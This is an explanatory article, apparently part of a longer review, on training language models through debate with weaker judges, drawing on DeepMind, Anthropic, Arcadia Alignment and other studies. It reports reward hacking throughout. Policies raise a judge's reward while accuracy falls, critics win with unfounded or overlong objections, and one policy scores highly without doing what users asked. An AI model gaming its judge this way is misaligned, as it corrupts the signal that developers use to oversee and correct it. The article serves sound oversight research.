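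People who had read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who had not. The researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75 percent. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did make people more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong.

The arguments appear to have worked by making people defer less to the model. This helps when the model is wrong and can hurt when it is right, as in Kenton and colleagues' open debates. When a model is right three times out of four, there are few mistakes to catch, so the benefit may not show up in overall accuracy. For developers who want to avoid rewarding errors, the judge's accuracy on the model's wrong answers may matter more than overall accuracy.

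More evidence does not always correct a judge's trust in a model. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people searched online to check a model's answers and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

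## Training a model on a judge's verdicts after a debate

A debate can make a judge more accurate and still be a poor way to train a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured judges' verdicts without training any model on them. When developers train on verdicts, each update changes the answers, the critiques, and the mistakes the judge has to catch.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

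In a common design, one model plays two roles. As the *answerer*, it solves a problem. As the *critic*, it reads the solution and argues against it. A judge then rules on the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this design in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they ask the judge for eight independent verdicts on each debate. If *r* is the share that favors the answerer, then

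answerer's reward = *r*, critic's reward = 1 − *r*

With six of eight verdicts in its favor, the answerer earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

The developers train the answerer by comparing several solutions to the same problem, and the critic by comparing several critiques of the same solution. Suppose a solution contains the sign error and the critic writes four different critiques of it. The judge gives eight verdicts after each critique, and favors the answerer in 6, 6, 6 and 2 of them. The critic's rewards are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so the last critique has an advantage of 0.375 and becomes more likely.

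After training, developers keep only the answerer's first response, as the researchers explain in a blog post about the study. Developers can tolerate false accusations from the critic as long as the rewards train the answerer to be right.

A judge that does well in a single test can still give harmful rewards. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are wrong in a way that the judge always approves. The judge rules correctly on all the others and approves 60 percent of them. This judge would score 99 percent on a test. But if developers repeatedly retrain the model on its approved answers, each round multiplies the odds of getting one of these wrong answers by 1/0.6. After nine rounds, about half of the model's answers are wrong in this way.

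An inaccurate judge can still improve a model. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment point out that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. A judge that approves only 10 percent of right answers and 2 percent of wrong ones is still five times as likely to reward a right answer as a wrong one.

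### Early experiments with assigned sides

In Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan describes training versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge could not read. Each debater had to defend one of two answers and wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. Its reward was the judge's logit for its answer minus the logit for the other. If the judge gave the debater's answer an 80 percent probability, the debater received log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and its opponent received −1.4.

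The debaters became more convincing, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent. But Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy did not depend strongly on the debaters' skill. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from a better judge rather than better arguments.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed during debate training. They trained Llama 3 8B on similar questions with a variant of direct preference optimization. The ordinary method records only which of two speeches did better, but theirs also uses the size of the difference. If two speeches for the same side leave the judge with confidence *r*₁ and *r*₂ in that side, the training target is

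P(first speech preferred) = σ(7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Confidences of 0.7 and 0.6 give a target of 67 percent, while 0.9 and 0.3 give almost 99 percent.

Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although the debaters never saw the correct answers. Training consultants had no such effect. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the hidden story, so the judge had more evidence. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals mattered. Judges were right 77 percent of the time after debates and 75 percent after double consultancy, which has no rebuttals.

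In both experiments, training made the debaters better advocates. They had to defend their assigned answers even when those were wrong, so the results don't show whether a judge's verdicts can teach a model to answer correctly.

### Selecting answers instead of training on them

Gould and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose its own answers to 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. They used best-of-n sampling to imitate the effect of training. For each question they drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. They then gave more weight to the solutions that a weaker judge preferred and, to imitate a trained critic, to the critiques that most lowered the judge's rating of a solution.

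Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but made results worse on the Lean proofs, where letting the answerer think longer worked better than debate.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on average. Arcadia Alignment calls this inconclusive, because stronger selection also made the estimates noisier. Selection helped on some programming problems where the critic could sometimes work out an input that made the program fail.

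One of these problems asked how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a center with two neighbors, the program's formula gave 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and left the judge 59 percent confident in the program. A stronger critique gave 4 as the right value, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The program was wrong, but the right value is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first neighbor and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge reached the correct verdict because of a miscalculation, so the reward would have reinforced a critique that contained a false claim.

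### Training against a frozen, weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used full reinforcement learning to train a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on math problems like those in the AIME contest. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. They knew the answers but used them only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems held out from training.

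| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Training on the judge's verdicts after a debate closed about 45 percent of the performance gap between training on the judge's verdicts without a debate and training on verified answers. All three policies surpassed the judge, which could solve only 66.7 percent of these problems itself.

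The difference was larger later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, a pattern known as *reward hacking*. With debate, accuracy leveled off near its peak. This matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). If the judge approves *a* right and *b* wrong answers, and rejects *c* right and *d* wrong ones, then

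MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.80 and the MCC is 0.58. If the model learns to make its answers more convincing but no more correct, the judge might approve 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.96 while the MCC falls to 0.24. During actual training, the MCC declined steadily when the judge worked alone but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

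The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than the difference in later training. The researchers calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled four debate runs with different settings but had only one run with verified answers. Debate used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the answerer, so some of the delay in reward hacking could come from slower training.

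A further experiment with a fifth of the training data suggests why a judge's errors have so much influence. When rewards were based on verified answers, the model improved much more on its training problems than on new ones. This gap was smaller when the rewards came from the judge. The researchers think this is because a judge's weakness tends to be the same from problem to problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model can learn to exploit the judge from relatively few examples, even if most of the judge's verdicts are correct.

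Debate also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge was least reliable alone, more reliable with a critic, and most reliable with both a critic and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the policy trained on its verdicts came close to the accuracy of the policy trained on the verdicts of the normal judge with a critic. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge.

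The DeepMind study and the best-of-n study differ on whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, frozen critics gave results no better than the judge alone, which the researchers take as evidence that the critic must improve along with the answerer. In the best-of-n study, an untrained critic was usually enough. The results may differ because long training lets an answerer learn to defeat a fixed critic, while choosing among a few dozen solutions does not. Neither study tested this explanation.

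### A critic that knows the truth but can't convince the judge

During debate training, the critic's reward stopped rising early. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained it separately on solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time they used the true labels, in two versions of the task:

| Task | What earns the critic a reward |
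|---|---|
| Classify | Its own assessment of the solution is correct |
| Convince | The judge's verdict is correct after reading the critic's contribution |

The critic learned to classify solutions accurately. When it had to convince the judge, its reward rose only slowly.

The model could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones. The classification task rewarded it directly for doing so, but in the other task, doing so earned a higher reward only if it changed the judge's verdict. The same obstacle can keep the answerer in an ordinary debate from learning what the critic knows. If the judge approves a faulty solution even though the critic noticed the error, the answerer earns the same reward as if nobody had noticed it.

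The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or too noisy, either of which would slow the critic's learning. A stubborn judge keeps its initial verdict whatever the critic writes. If it approves a wrong solution after both a precise critique and a useless one, both critiques earn 0, so both have an advantage of 0. If its verdict never changes and it judges 80 percent of solutions correctly, the critic's average reward stays at 0.8 throughout training.

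A noisy judge responds to better critiques, but its verdicts also vary by chance. Suppose a good critique raises the probability of a correct verdict from 50 to 55 percent. With eight verdicts per critique, chance alone gives each reward a standard deviation of about 0.18, more than three times the difference of 0.05. It would take about 100 critiques of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors. More verdicts per critique would reduce this noise but would not help with a stubborn judge.

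The critic may also have been unable to explain what it knew. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that models critiquing summaries and answers to simple artificial problems did not describe all the flaws they could detect, and found no evidence that this gap was closing in larger models. Even so, people who saw the critiques found a deliberately planted flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people who worked without them.

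Convincing the judge was also harder than ordinary debate. The critic had to defend right solutions as well as refute wrong ones, whereas in debate it always argues against the answerer. The judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. A mistake in the reasoning doesn't prove the answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem again to be sure.

The two tasks differ, so their rewards are not directly comparable, and the slow progress doesn't show how much of the critic's information the judge failed to use. To separate the possible causes, researchers could give the judge critiques that a mathematician had checked. If it still approved the wrong solutions, the problem would be in the judge. If it rejected them, the critic's explanations would be the more likely problem. Repeating each verdict many times would show how much of the remaining variation was noise.

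### The cost of short critiques

Debate training worked at DeepMind only after the researchers limited what the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer. The judge gave too much weight to length, so the critic won on almost every problem and the answerer's accuracy collapsed. When the critic almost always wins, correct and incorrect solutions both earn about 0, so the answerer has almost nothing to learn from.

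The critic starts with an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes and can adapt its attack. Instructions alone did not restrain it. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was still 1 − *r*, which was higher when the judge rejected them. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. The limits applied only to the text that the judge saw, so the critic could still reason at length in private. All three limits produced similar accuracy and kept the critic from dominating the game, except that at 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes did dominate.

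A short critique is enough when the error is a single false claim. In one debate, the answerer was looking for the minimum of an expression and assumed that a cubic equation had three positive roots at a certain value. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the equation had only one real root at that value, and the judge rejected the answer.

The researchers acknowledge in their blog post that the limits may also keep the judge from catching subtle flaws. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that the limits did little harm on these problems within that range. They don't show what a critic could achieve with 500 words and a judge not swayed by length.

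Making solutions easier to check was not a substitute for debate. When the answerer wrote short numbered steps for a judge working alone, accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and later fell faster.

### When training exploits the judge

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained an answerer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the answerer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with unfounded objections, and reward hacking got worse during training. The two results are compatible if the judge rejected many right answers but still rejected wrong ones more often.

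The problems in that study were also easier for the models. At the start, the policy could solve most of them and judge solutions well. Its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used harder problems, on which the answerer and the critic both had more to learn. A critic with little left to learn about finding errors can still raise its reward by becoming more persuasive, which may explain part of the difference.

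Prover–estimator debate has a theoretical guarantee against obfuscated arguments, but the evidence on it is much weaker. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B in the two roles and found that they exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies. The guarantee applies to the best strategies, which training may never find. But a model this small is a poor test of the protocol, since the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even before training.

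*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring give better rewards, in an experiment without critics. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120B, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores and had the large model evaluate the results.

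Judges that scored answers without reasoning led to reward hacking at every size up to 14 billion parameters, though larger judges delayed it. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned rising scores from both their judge and the large model. A judge's agreement with the large model did not predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, but the policies that the large model rated highly were the ones trained with the smaller judge.

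When the researchers read the answers from the most successful of these policies, they found that it had learned to get high scores from the large model without doing what users had asked. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also chose its answers over those from Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on a creative-writing test. The reasoning judges had passed on more of the large model's preferences, including its mistakes.

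For debate training on tasks without an answer key, the DeepMind researchers suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, to measure whether answers improve. The result from Liu, Yu and colleagues complicates this next step, because such a measurement would have indicated success in their experiment, and only reading the answers revealed the failure.
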